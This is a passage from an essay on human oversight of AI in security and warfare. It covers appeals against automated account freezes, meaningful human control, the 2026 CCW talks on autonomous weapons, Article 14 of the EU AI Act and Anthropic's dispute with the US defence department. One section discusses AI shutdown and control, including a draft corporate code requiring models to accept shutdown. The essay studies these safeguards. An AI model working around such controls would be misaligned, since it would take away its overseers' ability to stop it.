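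A ministry may object that such details would teach attackers how to avoid detection. British courts deal with this problem in some terrorism cases by using special advocates. These lawyers have security clearance and see the secret evidence on the suspect's behalf, but normally can't discuss it with the suspect. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must still know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

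The speed of appeals matters too. Suppose that 100 innocent people a year have their accounts frozen and all of them appeal successfully. If each appeal takes two weeks, together they lose 1,400 days of access to their money. If each takes two days, they lose 200, even though the system makes the same number of mistakes.

A safeguard has to work before the attack to protect the target of a missile. An army that accepted this claim would therefore have to give up some attacks when the enemy jams its radio, or send a pilot or soldiers instead.

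### Practice that harms nobody

An official who is accountable for a veto can fairly ask for the skill and time to use it, but not for practice that leaves more innocent people without access to their money.

The ministry could avoid this by having analysts decide cases before they see the system's answer, while the system's answer takes effect as usual. Twenty analysts who each took 100 cases a year would cover 2,000 of the 5,000 freezes. About 40 of those accounts would belong to innocent people. If the analysts' doubts led investigators to 25 of them, the ministry could release them early. It would also have some independent evidence about the system. The analysts should also review some accounts that the system left alone, or nobody would notice the attackers it misses.

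### Who holds the off switch?

Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. The ministry could have full control over the national system while Elena had none.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models illustrates the difference. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

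If the training works, such a code would partly answer Sparrow's worry about a machine that nobody can stop, but it wouldn't answer Elena's complaint about the ministry. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In Elena's country the minister decides who is authorised, so a perfectly obedient system wouldn't protect her from the minister.

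Elena needs other people to have some control over the system. A court could release a single account, and parliament could suspend the whole programme. The law could also require the ministry to publish any change in what counts as suspicious. The state could keep its own copy of the software, or pay a second supplier to stay ready, in case its current supplier threatens to withdraw.

But a right to switch the system off is of little use if exercising it would leave the country undefended. Chin and colleagues list what a group needs to be in control: the ability to set goals and change them later; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and subordinates whose goals fit its own. A time limit on the system's mandate secures only the chance to change goals.

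Such a limit is still useful, especially if the mandate ends after five years unless parliament votes to renew it. If parliament couldn't agree, the power would then return to it by default. But parliament can only realistically let the mandate lapse if the ministry keeps some staff who can do the work. The 400 analysts used to make 1,000 freezes a year, so at the same rate 100 of them could handle the 250 most urgent cases each year. This fallback would be expensive and, in normal times, much worse than the system, but it would let parliament refuse a bad renewal. The US Naval Academy took a similar precaution in 2015, when it brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

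### What makes human control meaningful?

Campaigners and diplomats often combine several of these demands in one phrase, *meaningful human control*. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and people have disagreed about its meaning ever since. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the best-known definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and set two conditions:

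- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a truck, and the truck pulls into a hospital courtyard, where the commander would not want an attack. If the drone attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition, even if an operator presses a button to approve each strike. If it detects the hospital and turns away, it may meet the condition without any input from an operator. On this account, putting a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

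The definition suits people who worry about responsibility gaps, because the tracing condition requires someone who can answer for the result. But it doesn't secure what Shany and Shereshevsky want for Marek. His enemies wanted to kill soldiers like him, and if the commander understood the drone and accepted responsibility for it, both conditions could be met even though nobody could hold fire at the end.

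The definition doesn't protect Elena much either. If the minister wanted to punish journalists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that this isn't a *moral* reason, so a system that responded to it wouldn't be under meaningful control. But Elena would have no way to find out that this was happening or to stop it.

The philosopher Linda Eggert warns in *Rethinking "Meaningful Human Control"* (2024) that human control may not deliver what people expect of it. It may not make attacks more lawful, because a frightened pilot who is fully in control can break the law more often than a machine would. It may not protect the dignity of targets either, because someone can fully control a strike while seeing only a name and a score. If Eggert is right, showing that a human was in control isn't enough, and a government has to check separately whether it has met each of these expectations.

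Looser standards are even easier to satisfy. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A duty officer with ten minutes to cancel a freeze provides some oversight, and an auditor who reads the records a year later might too. The Pope also said that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that many of the ethical principles are already known but the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

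### The weapons talks

The greatest effort to regulate autonomous weapons has come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussion, its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to the legal news site Jurist.

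The United States argues that international law already governs how armies fight and favours voluntary guidelines. It had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

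Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The seven asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

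The CCW works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text at about two in the morning on the last night still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but Løvold thinks it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules under the convention.

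The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Armies could use others within limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use.

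These two prohibitions answer different objections. A ban on unpredictable weapons would protect the villagers near a battle, and engineers could satisfy it by building more predictable weapons. A ban on targeting people would cover the drone that killed Marek, no matter how predictable it was. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would extend that ban to weapons that target people in practice, even if not by design. This might include a drone that hunts for army trucks, since trucks usually have drivers.

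The Red Cross gives humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons for its position. The humanitarian and legal reasons, that autonomous weapons cause greater harm to civilians and make it difficult to comply with the law, are instrumental and would weaken if the weapons came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ethical reason, that such weapons in effect hand life-and-death decisions to machines, would not weaken. One of the organisation's experts said that anti-personnel autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, said that the decision whether to take a life must forever remain with a human being, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

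Part of the dispute about existing law may come from the same difference. The rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm are largely about what an attack does to people. A government that worries only about bad results can reasonably think these rules are enough if armies obey them. But the rules don't clearly require a human to make the final choice, so anyone who thinks Marek had a claim to a human decision has reason to want a new rule.

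### Article 14

The main rule on human oversight of AI for police and border agencies in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act (2024). It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that police, border officials and courts use. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

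The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception covers the authorities most likely to detain somebody because of a match.

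These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives powers to the overseer, not to the person the system flags. Those powers would help an official who has to answer for the system's arrests, but an official with 72 seconds for each file will rarely use them. Article 86 of the AI Act is more useful to the bakery owner, because it entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. (Article 22 of the GDPR provides a separate protection for solely automated decisions.) But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a security ministry might not have to comply with Article 14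 or Article 86.

### When a supplier refuses

Companies can also impose safeguards by restricting how customers use their AI systems. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow the use of its AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for either, DW reported. But he also said it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

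In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave different kinds of reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, but he allowed that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. That objection is instrumental, and it doesn't imply that Marek had a right to a human decision.

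Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on rights grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values and a threat to fundamental liberties. The US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these details into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to act lawfully wouldn't answer his objection, because he argued that the law has not caught up. Better performance wouldn't answer it either, because a more accurate picture of someone's private life is a greater intrusion. An exception for domestic surveillance doesn't protect foreigners, who may have the same interest in privacy.

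The government responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in Washington. The judge did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

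A supplier's refusal gives people limited protection, because the government can turn to another supplier. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Parnell's complaint also has some merit, because a company that could decide how an elected government defends the country would hold a power that voters don't control. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A law against mass surveillance would protect people better, since it would bind the government whichever supplier it chose, and voters could hold lawmakers to account for it.
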